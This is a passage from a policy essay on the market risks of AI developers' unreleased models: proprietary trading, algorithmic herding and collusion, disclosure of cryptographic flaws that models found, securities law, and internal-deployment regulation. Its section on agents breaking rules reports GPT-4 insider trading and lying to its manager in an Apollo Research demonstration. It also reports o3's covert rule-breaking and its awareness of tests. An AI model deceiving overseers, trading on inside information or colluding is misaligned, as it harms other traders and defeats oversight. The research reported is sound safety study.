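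If a developer found this edge in 200 stocks on each of 250 trading days, it would earn $2.3 billion a year, or about $580 million after the cost of selling. OpenAI lost $6.95 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks, so even $2.3 billion would cover only a third of that loss. An edge that large and that frequent is also far beyond anything the public tests suggest. Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion in the same quarter, so trading can earn enough to matter to a developer, but only if the developer can match one of the best trading firms in the world.

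The maximum profit per trade grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge from 0.5% to 1% multiplies the profit by eight, while cutting the edge to 0.05% reduces the profit to $46. Price impact is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a developer with a slight advantage would bother to trade, but a weaker objection to Mollick's argument, which concerns a superhuman model.

Competition also limits the profits. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the information would never reach prices. Informed traders must therefore earn some return on their research. When anyone can buy the same research, more traders do so until the return only just covers the cost. A developer with a model nobody else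 can buy could earn more, but only until rivals catch up. Its lead in forecasting might be as short as Mythos's lead in cyber skills.

The developer also has to compare trading with selling access. Selling access brings in revenue from many industries at once, and the customers, who know their industries better than the developer does, bear the business risk. A developer known to trade against its customers might also lose them, starting with hedge funds. Private trading makes the most sense for a developer that can't release its best model anyway, because it gives up no sales by trading. If safety concerns lead developers to withhold more models, the temptation to trade with those models will grow.

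### Shocks, herding and collusion

The usual defense of informed trading is that it makes prices more accurate, which helps companies and investors decide where to put money. A developer that bets against an overvalued company helps correct its price. But Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that a trader can profit from learning something slightly earlier than everyone else, even if the public gains almost nothing. If a developer sells on Monday because its model predicted Tuesday's news, its profit comes mostly from whoever buys on Monday.

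Some trading also makes markets less stable. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described two imaginary trading algorithms. "Val" estimates what assets are worth. It might work well for years, attract more money, and then fail when conditions change. Hall compared this to LTCM, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders that needed a rescue coordinated by the Federal Reserve in 1998. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do. It could learn that it earns most when markets are in turmoil, and so learn to make shocks worse.

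The bitcoin crash of December 2026 shows how Flo might operate. Traders with ten times leverage faced forced liquidation at about $53,500. An algorithm with this information could sell bitcoin to push the price down to that level, wait for the forced sales and buy back at a lower price. There is no evidence that anyone did this. Hall stressed that he was describing possible future risks, not something he saw in the markets of 2024.

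Hall also worried that AI traders would come to act alike. Ten funds that each buy or sell $100 million at random will typically leave an imbalance of about $316 million, since many of their orders cancel out. If they all follow the same advice, the imbalance is $1 billion. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira let language models trade with each other in a simulated stock market. The models kept to their assigned strategies, and their trading reproduced features of real markets, including bubbles. Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could lead many agents to make the same trades. Since the models traded only with one another, the study provides little evidence about whether they could beat a real market.

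Elm's results allow a rough check of whether different companies' models agree. On 9 of the 15 days, the average bets on shares by Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all pointed in the same direction. If each model had chosen a direction at random, they would have agreed on about two days. On three of the nine days, all four were wrong. People reading the same front page would also have agreed more often than chance, so the figure doesn't show that models herd more than humans do. Models can also trade differently when given identical instructions. In Alpha Arena, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini also bet on falling ones and Qwen used a lot of leverage.

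Herding is a stronger argument against selling one model to every fund than against letting a developer trade alone. A private model might even add variety to the market. The danger is that the developer could build large positions without other traders or supervisors knowing their size until it had to sell them.

Algorithms can also learn to collude without being told to. Hall cites a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) in which AI speculators earned almost as much as a full cartel would. When prices were easy to interpret, each algorithm learned to trade cautiously as long as the others did, and to punish them by trading aggressively when the price suggested that they had stopped. When prices were noisy, all of them learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases, prices became less informative and the market less liquid. The experiment used algorithms that learned by trial and error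 in a simplified market, so it shows that such collusion is possible but not how common it would be.

### When the agent breaks the rules

A developer might intend to trade honestly and still lose control of what its model does. In a 2023 demonstration by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, for example, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip about a merger after colleagues told it that their company was in trouble and that they were counting on it (Fortune, 2023). The model reasoned that the risk of not acting seemed to outweigh the risk of insider trading. It then told its manager that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and it lied again when the manager asked directly whether it had known of the merger. In further tests, GPT-4 was less likely to trade on the tip when under less pressure.

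The researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model, so the demonstration showed that this behavior was possible but not that it was common. Later work tested other temptations and more models. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked 12 models to play the chief executive of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to pay its debts. The models varied greatly in how readily they did so. Higher expected profits made misuse more likely and stricter regulation made it less likely, much as economic theory predicts for people.

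Training can reduce covert rule-breaking. Apollo and OpenAI reported in 2025 that teaching OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception cut its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. A developer therefore can't rely on good test results alone when deciding whether to give a model a trading account.

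Financial firms have reached a similar conclusion for their own reasons. According to *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, the large hedge fund Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade its AI system suggests, and other big funds use language models more for research than for autonomous trading. Hall suggested using AI to find trading signals and then putting them into simpler, more predictable programs. He also called for loss limits, human oversight and a switch to stop all trading at once.

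### What the law allows

Trading on one's own analysis is generally legal. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that merely possessing information that others lack does not create a duty to disclose it before trading. If a developer uses its model to analyze public filings and concludes that a company is overvalued, it can bet against that company, even if its model is much better than anyone else's. EU law does not normally treat research based on public data as inside information either.

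US insider-trading law would probably have allowed Anthropic itself, though not an employee acting alone, to bet against IBM before the COBOL post. The secret was Anthropic's own, so the company would have deceived nobody to whom it owed a duty. The EU ban is stricter and might have prohibited the trade if IBM's shares also traded there. Anthropic could not trade its own shares in either place while hiding important news from investors.

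Trading on its own announcements may be the easiest way for a developer to make money in markets, because it requires no superhuman forecasting. Elm's models had the next day's headlines, which ordinary traders never have, but a developer knows some headlines in advance because it writes the announcements that move other companies' shares. IBM's 13% fall in one day was 26 times the edge in the example above.

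Companies and hedge funds type their plans into AI models under contracts that usually promise confidentiality. A developer that traded on those prompts could be liable for misappropriation, much like an employee who trades on an employer's secrets.

Rules against market manipulation apply however good the underlying analysis is. They prohibit a developer from exaggerating what its model can do in order to profit from a fall in a competitor's shares. They also prohibit spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader plans to cancel and so creating a false impression of demand. US law requires an intention to cancel, and it is unclear whose intention counts if a model works out the tactic by itself. EU law is easier to apply here because it covers orders that send misleading signals even if nobody meant them to. US law is also harder to apply to collusion that models learn by themselves,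 because the main US law against cartels requires an agreement between competitors.

### Allow, disclose, separate or ban

No authority has set rules specifically for trading by AI developers, and which authority could set them is a separate question. The options in the table build on existing rules for banks and investment funds.

| Option | What it would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The developer trades under the laws that apply to everyone | Nobody outside knows how much it trades or with which model |
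| Disclose | The developer reports its trading profits, the models it uses and any exclusive deals | Reports come late, and detailed ones reveal the strategy |
| Separate | A trading unit has its own staff and no access to release plans or customers' data | The parent company still profits and still chooses which model the unit gets |
| Ban | The developer may not trade for profit or sell exclusive access for trading | Markets lose some useful information, and the trading may move to a friendly fund |

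Existing disclosure rules would reveal only part of the trading. Investment managers, including some companies that trade for themselves, generally have to report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter if they have more than $100 million in listed US shares. The reports leave out bitcoin, most futures, short sales, and anything bought and sold within the quarter, so a developer could follow every rule and still hide most of a short-term strategy.

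The Volcker Rule is a precedent for a ban. It stops US banks from trading for their own profit but lets them hedge risks and serve customers. A developer would need similar exceptions to invest its cash and hedge against exchange-rate changes. The case for a ban is weaker than it was for banks in one way, because a developer has no insured deposits to put at risk, but stronger in another, because a developer can control news that takes 13% off another company's value, which a bank rarely does.

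A blanket ban seems premature while no developer is known to trade with its own model and public models still trade poorly on their own. Some narrower limits would place little burden on developers. A developer should not trade on its own unannounced results or release plans, even where the law permits it, and it should keep customers' prompts away from anyone who trades. It should disclose publicly whether it trades for profit and whether any fund has exclusive or early access to its models. If it does trade, it should do so through a separate unit that uses only models other customers can buy on the same terms. The developer would then have no financial reason to keep a model unreleased, and its trading could not depend on an ability that no outsider has examined.

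The same limits should apply to exclusive deals, or a developer could avoid them by lending its model to a hedge fund for a share of the profits. Early access for security work, such as the banks' use of Mythos to find flaws, should still be allowed if the contract forbids trading with the model.

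## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

A security researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the people who can fix it and keeps the details from everyone else until it is fixed. But financial regulators want all investors to hear price-moving news at the same time. If an unreleased model finds a flaw that attackers could exploit and news of it could move prices, the developer can't fully satisfy both rules.

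### How each rule can do harm

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security practice, usually works to a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to issue a fix before it publishes the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, but it works only if somebody can repair the flaw. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5, 2026, are "in the underlying mathematics", according to their joint statement, so no supplier can issue a patch. Every bank, browser and phone that relies on an affected method has to switch to another. The two companies know exactly what is wrong, and they still expect their own switch to last into the first half of 2027.

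Telling only the people who can help is selective disclosure, and each of them becomes an insider. Suppose that anyone who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance each week of leaking it or trading on it. If *n* people know for *w* weeks and act independently, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999ⁿʷ

| People who know | Weeks | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% |
| 20 | 26 | 41% |
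| 500 | 1 | 39% |
| 500 | 4 | 86% |

The 0.1% is an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small rate. A developer can keep a secret among a few people for months or among many for days, but probably not among many for months. It should therefore brief large groups last and publish soon afterward.

A vague public warning shortens the insiders' advantage but leaves everyone else guessing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two experts who disagreed about whether RSA was safe. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer working from the NSA's public text, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" and that RSA might do as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum method would not be a great threat without progress in building quantum computers. Matthew Prince of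 Cloudflare, who had been at a briefing, told readers to assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Investors could not tell which of them was right about RSA.

Full disclosure would settle such arguments, but an attacker could use the details before most defenders had switched. In mathematics even a hint can help, because someone who knows that a method exists, and roughly where to look, will search harder and longer.

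### Five ways to handle a finding

| Option | Attackers | Defenders | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Learn nothing until they find the flaw themselves | Can't prepare, apart from the developer | Equally ignorant, apart from insiders |
| Government first | Learn little unless someone leaks | Official networks can start to switch | Officials know before the market |
| Briefings for selected firms | Have more people to steal the secret from | Suppliers can prepare repairs for their customers | Staff at the briefed firms know before the market |
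| Public statement without detail | Learn that a flaw exists and perhaps where to look | Can all start, but may not know what to replace first | Hear at the same time, but have to guess how bad it is |
| Full publication with outside review | Get the method | Know exactly what to replace | Can rely on independent experts |

Keeping a weakness secret protects the public only until someone else finds it. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would be stronger evidence that a third developer will soon find them too. Even without that evidence, a plan that depends on rivals not finding them for several years looks unsafe.

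Governments can act on a secret discovery without publishing it, but they also have reasons to keep it secret. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could want a weakness to remain unfixed. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The NSA urged people to abandon the weak methods, which seems inconsistent with a plan to exploit them for long. British officials also knew of the discovery by December 3, so it was not purely an American secret.

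The case for full publication is strongest for methods that few people use yet. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave the details and stated that neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes in public, because the world is still choosing its new ones. If a scheme failed ten years after banks had adopted it, the damage could be much greater than if it failed now.

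Green's argument doesn't extend to methods that already protect bank accounts. For those, it makes sense to disclose in stages, first to the government and a few suppliers, then in full to the public once most users have switched. How long the switch takes depends on how easily systems can change algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness. This agility also helps investors, because a faster switch shortens the period in which insiders know more than they do.

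### The choices of late 2026

Anthropic handled the lattice papers of November 30 well in most respects. A panel of outside cryptographers saw them first, and because Anthropic published the method, NIST could assess the work and reassure users within days. The papers' one serious fault was their timing. Anthropic had also reported a different set of weaknesses to the government and was discussing with officials when to disclose them. It may not have known that the NSA's warning would come two days after the papers. But it would have been prudent to say that the papers were unrelated to any other reported finding, and Anthropic said so only on December 5.

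The government learned of the undisclosed weaknesses first, then selected firms, and then the public, which got no details. That order was sensible, but the execution was poor, partly because Prince, an executive who had been briefed, improvised. He confirmed in posts that there was a secret, called it urgent and withheld the rest, which gave traders reason to imagine the worst. Anyone who gets a briefing should agree beforehand to say nothing or to use a shared statement.

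The official warning also left out facts that would have been of little use to an attacker. By Saturday the companies were willing to reveal who had made the discoveries and to say that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. The NSA's notice on Wednesday would have been easier to reconcile with that day's joint agency statement if it had included both facts and repeated the statement's reassurance. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' later statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent. Bitcoin had fallen by about 30% in the meantime. The companies and officials had consulted closely since the discoveries, so they could have agreed on the wording earlier, even if it took three days.

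It is much harder to decide if they should have revealed whether elliptic curves were affected, which was the fact bitcoin's owners most needed. If Valsorda guessed correctly, competent attackers could make the same guess, so keeping the type of method secret achieved little. If he was wrong, a denial would have calmed the market with no apparent harm to security. But if officials routinely deny false guesses, everyone will take their next refusal to comment as confirmation. Intelligence agencies refuse to comment on true and false stories alike for this reason. On balance, a developer should name the family of methods once credible experts have identified it in public and suppliers have had time to start their repairs. Before that, it should refuse all comment on particular products.

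The vague warning had some benefit. Within hours, the owners of four wallets untouched for almost 17 years moved a total of 200 bitcoins (about $10 million at that day's prices) to safer addresses, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The owners may have had other reasons, but unlike silence, the warning gave people with exposed coins a chance to act.

A panel like the one for the lattice papers could have narrowed the gap between the official warning and the companies' reassurance. Neither company has announced an outside review of the undisclosed weaknesses, so the public had to rely on the finders and on governments. Reviewers can check some claims without learning how the attack works. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages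 of their choosing. The developer could even keep the code and return only the forged signatures. An attack that merely reduces the work needed is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but Green warns that experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means. The reviewers would also be insiders, so they would need the same trading ban as everyone else who hears early.

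The time of publication also matters. The NSA's warning was circulating while the New York stock market was open. The companies' statement came out on a Saturday, so shareholders had the rest of the weekend to read it before they could trade. Bitcoin trades all week, so no release time avoids trading hours, but a developer can at least release a warning and its explanation together.

### What securities law requires

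American law does not require a listed company to disclose everything investors would like to know. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A developer that never mentions an unreleased model is therefore fairly safe from such a suit, but one that praises its containment of models and omits a recent escape risks one.

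The strictest duties apply when a company sells shares to the public. It has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes the business, the accounts and the risk factors (the main things that could make the investment go wrong). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or omitted a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

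After listing, the company must file regular reports and announce certain events, such as a change of chief executive, within four business days. A discovery by a model is not one of those events. In 2023 the SEC added serious cyberattacks on the company itself, but let the attorney general postpone an announcement that would endanger national security or public safety. That exception is a useful precedent for AI developers because it lets a named official put defenders' needs ahead of investors' for a limited time.

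Nasdaq's rules go further than the statutes. They call for listed developers to disclose material information promptly, though a developer may wait if it has a legitimate reason, for as long as it can keep the information confidential. If rumors cause unusual trading, the exchange can press the company for a clear announcement. EU law puts a similar duty on companies with shares listed in the EU.

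Companies also have to correct a statement once they learn that it was false when they made it. American courts disagree about whether a company has to update a statement that was true at the time and has since become misleading. This distinction matters for models still in training. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't break into payment software. If a better test shows that the model could do so all along, the developer has to correct the announcement. If the model gains the skill a month later, it is unclear whether the developer has to update the announcement. A developer can avoid the problem by dating each claim and naming the version of the model it tested.

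Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") is the SEC's rule on selective disclosure. It applies when a company gives material nonpublic information about itself to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company must give the public the same information at the same time, or within about a day of noticing if the disclosure was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. Only the SEC can enforce it.

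Regulation FD would have done little in December 2026, because the findings concerned other people's encryption rather than Anthropic's business, and the rule does not restrict what a company tells officials or suppliers. Google is a harder case because it both owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion. If Anthropic told Google in confidence that its next model would be late, the rule's confidentiality exception would probably apply, but if it told a fund manager informally, it would have to disclose the delay publicly.

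The rule binds only companies that have registered their shares. OpenAI was still preparing for a public offering in early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A private developer still has to obey the ban on fraud when it or its staff sell shares to investors.

### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares rose on their first day on Nasdaq, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Anthropic was a listed company, subject to all the duties above, when the government issued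 its warning two weeks later.

The amendments show how a risk factor can change as evidence comes in. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 2 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later it said it had done so. Anthropic had good legal reasons to replace "may". In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing a security failure as a mere possibility after discovering one.

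In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the second amendment, Anthropic gave the opposite verdict on that model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both documents can be right because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That is a fair reading, and Anthropic called its verdict on the model uncertain. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news. The firmer statement appeared in the document over which investors can sue, which may not be a coincidence.

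Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the original filing plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, making Anthropic sound like a normal business. He also reads it as staking the business on AI that improves itself. But SecurityWeek highlighted the filing's warning that models might develop faster than adequate safety measures. A prospectus can include a warning and still give it too little emphasis. The practical test is whether a company describes a danger to shareholders as plainly as it does in its own safety reports. If it doesn't, a court may treat the milder description as a half-truth.

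The companies made their encryption discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic knew of its findings when it sold shares in the offering. Even if it did, it probably had no duty to disclose them. Flaws in widely used encryption don't obviously reduce the earnings of a company that had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and finding them may even advertise its models. The answer would be different for a company that earned its money from bitcoin. The SEC could ask for the dates privately and check the offering without helping an attacker.

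Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to put security first. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Directors can use this duty to justify an expensive delay to a model, but not a misleading statement about it.

### Proposals for reporting on internal models

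Securities law covers a developer's own shares, but much of what matters to markets is a model's effect on other companies. Routine reports on internal models could fill some of that gap. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. Their questions include how long models work without human direction, roughly how many employees have access and what share of computing goes to internal models. For developers that can't answer everything, the priorities are how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, which worrying behaviors the developer monitors, what safeguards it has, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews.

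One proposal is for developers to publish a summary and send the details to regulators or independent evaluators. It recommends regular reports over a section in each system card, because a system card appears only when a developer releases a model. California and New York already require confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A threat to a market would not trigger the 24-hour deadline.

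Developers object that reports would reveal trade secrets. A rival that learned of a large shift in a developer's use of computing power could infer that a new training run had begun, and might speed up its own work. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can publish rounded or relative figures, delay the most sensitive facts and give exact numbers only to people who have signed confidentiality agreements. These measures largely answer the objection, since developers already disclose a lot when it suits them. Anthropic, for example, announced that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive.

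The security objection is that describing safeguards helps an attacker, or the model itself, get around them. According to the paper, a developer can usually describe training methods safely but should describe monitoring systems only in outline. Regulators would get the rest through the encrypted channels that auditors use. That seems right for monitoring but less reassuring for a new method of attack, because one careless or dishonest recipient could leak it, and a regulator rarely needs the method to judge the danger.

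A company that has to publish its problems may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews as one remedy. They concede that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can later be used against them. Zinner's comparison of Anthropic's documents suggests that accurate statements scattered across several places will be a more common problem than misleading ones.

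These proposals have another drawback for markets that the paper doesn't discuss. Detailed private reports create new insiders at every regulator and evaluator that receives them. The public summary could move prices too if it reports a leap in hacking skill, much as the leaked draft hit cybersecurity shares in March 2026. Developers should therefore publish the summary at a preannounced time when the stock market is closed, and send regulators the private version then too, unless they need it earlier to act. The paper's plan includes neither precaution.

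On September 24, 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a related bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission handles consumer protection and competition, not share trading, so it would need an arrangement with the SEC for disclosures that could move prices. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

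### A model notice

Anthropic's July post is a good pattern for the wording because its opening summary names what the attacks weaken and then says that they affect no system in use. If the developer can't yet describe a weakness in full, the notice should also state how confident the developer is, who already knows, and when the next update will come. A date for the next update gives people a reason to wait instead of trading on rumors. The government and any briefed companies should publish the same text at the same time. The developer, dates and figures in this example are invented.

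> *March 3, 5:00 p.m. New York time*
> 
> One of our unreleased models has found a weakness in a method that some payment systems use to sign digital messages. An attacker could use the weakness to forge a signature, but not to read encrypted messages. It does not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and is unrelated to the papers we published in February. We know of no attack that uses it. We are confident that the weakness is real because our model forged valid signatures, using shortened keys, on messages chosen by five outside cryptographers. We are much less sure what an attack on full-length keys would cost. We estimate between $50 million and $2 billion, and we expect the cost to fall. We told the US government on January 12, the five cryptographers on February 8 and nine software suppliers on February 24. All of them have agreed not to trade on the information, and our staff are under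 the same ban. We are withholding the method and the name of the signature scheme while suppliers prepare replacements. Until our next update, we will not comment on rumors about particular products, whether they are true or false. We will publish the update at 5:00 p.m. on March 17, even if nothing has changed, and sooner if we learn of an attack.

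## Supervising developers from outside

A bank examiner can ask a bank how it would cope if its payment software failed, and an AI safety institute can, with the developer's agreement, test whether a model can break that software. No authority is responsible for both assessments, and none has a clear duty to ask how news of an unreleased model could affect market prices.

### What each authority can demand

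| Authority | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Accurate filings from listed companies; documents and testimony in an investigation | No general right to see a model or its test results |
| US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Reports of large futures positions; evidence in fraud cases | The same |
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Data on financial firms | Little power over companies outside finance |
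| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Information and recovery tests from financial firms and from suppliers the Treasury designates as critical | No power over a developer the Treasury has not designated |
| EU financial authorities | Much the same, with inspections of critical technology suppliers | Cover services to finance, not a supplier's other work |
| US and UK AI testing institutes | Nothing; they test by agreement | A developer can refuse |
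| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, corrective measures | No role in supervising banks or trading |

The SEC has more power over Anthropic than over an unlisted developer, because it can ask Anthropic to explain or correct a filing. It can subpoena either if it suspects fraud. Subpoenas help catch an insider who has already traded, but they usually come too late to prevent the trade.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs, looks for threats to the whole US financial system, so it seems the natural place to consider unreleased models. It can warn Congress, recommend rules to its member agencies and bring them together to share information. But it can put a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision only if at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets come from financial activities. Anthropic, which earns its money by selling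 access to models, falls far below that threshold.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute know more about unreleased models than any financial regulator, but no law requires developers to give them access. The EU AI Office has both technical staff and legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. But its job is to enforce the AI Act, and it would have to rely on other authorities to judge how a model's capabilities could affect a clearing house.

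The encryption warning of December 2026 followed the same division. No financial regulator signed the official statements, although most of the visible damage occurred in the cryptocurrency market.

### California, New York and the EU code

Three sets of rules cover models that only their developer uses. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which are about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Each must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation,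 which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but takes effect only on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the main differences: developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires quarterly reports unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. The regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, so reports on internal models will go to an agency with some knowledge of finance.

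Both states define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
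- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Property can be "tangible or intangible" under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), so money in an account and bitcoins probably count. A fall in the value of shares does not count, because SB 53 excludes "loss of value of equity" and the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) contains the same rule. The exclusion makes sense up to a point, since without it a model that took customers from a listed rival might count as causing a catastrophe.

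The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no dollar threshold. It requires the developers that sign it to assess four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and to look for other large-scale risks to public safety or society. The table applies the three texts to events like those in earlier sections. Its answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on the texts.

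| Event | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone steals $2 billion from banks | Counts | Counts |
| A criminal directs a stolen model to do the same | Probably doesn't count, because a human is in charge | Counts as a cyberattack |
| A model acting alone stops payments at 240 banks for ten days, but no money is missing | Unclear, because lost business may not be lost property | Counts if it is large enough to harm society |
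| News of a model's code-breaking takes $200 billion off cryptocurrencies | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| News of a model takes 13% off IBM's shares | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| An employee trades on test results | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, but market-abuse law applies |

The fall in cryptocurrencies does not meet the state test because owners still had their coins after the price fell, and no model had attacked anyone or escaped control. The rule on equity would not obviously exclude it, since a bitcoin is not a share in a company. A theft by a model acting alone could meet the test. At the December 1 price, the model would have to steal about 16,800 bitcoins to pass $1 billion, which is less than 1% of those with exposed keys.

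An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered more. According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, the draft counted damage to "rights in money or property". That wording is a better fit than the final text for a bank customer who can't access a deposit.

The threshold also limits which incidents developers must report. If a model under test broke into one bank and caused $50 million in losses, the developer would generally not have to tell either state. The developer would have to report the incident if the model had deceived it to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

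### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares these rules with a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and identifies three gaps. All three matter more for markets, where a few days of secrecy can be worth a lot of money.

One gap is that the scope of these rules is unclear. Both state laws require developers to review their safety assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean many users, long use or heavy reliance on the results. The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those built solely for scientific research. The paper argues that a model used to speed up commercial development should not qualify for the exemption, but this reading is untested. The federal bill defines deployment as giving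 access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on unapproved deployment would not apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company plans to keep for itself. A market-moving discovery may well come in the first weeks of use, when staff can still describe everything they do with the model as research.

Checking compliance at fixed times leaves another gap. Staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants, whereas a public model has versions and release dates. If discoveries occur at random times, a quarterly report will describe them about 45 days late on average. The EU code instead requires an update when a change seriously undermines the developer's safety case, but the developer judges whether it has. The developer could consider each of ten small changes unimportant even if together they teach a model to attack payment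 software.

Regulators also lack information, because users and outside researchers cannot observe an internal model as they can a public one. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their models. Both states receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. In the EU, a developer must submit a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

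Employees may then be the only reliable source on violations. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and the paper finds no equivalent in New York's law. People have a stronger incentive to report insider trading, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC may therefore learn of a suspicious trade before any AI regulator knows about the model behind it.

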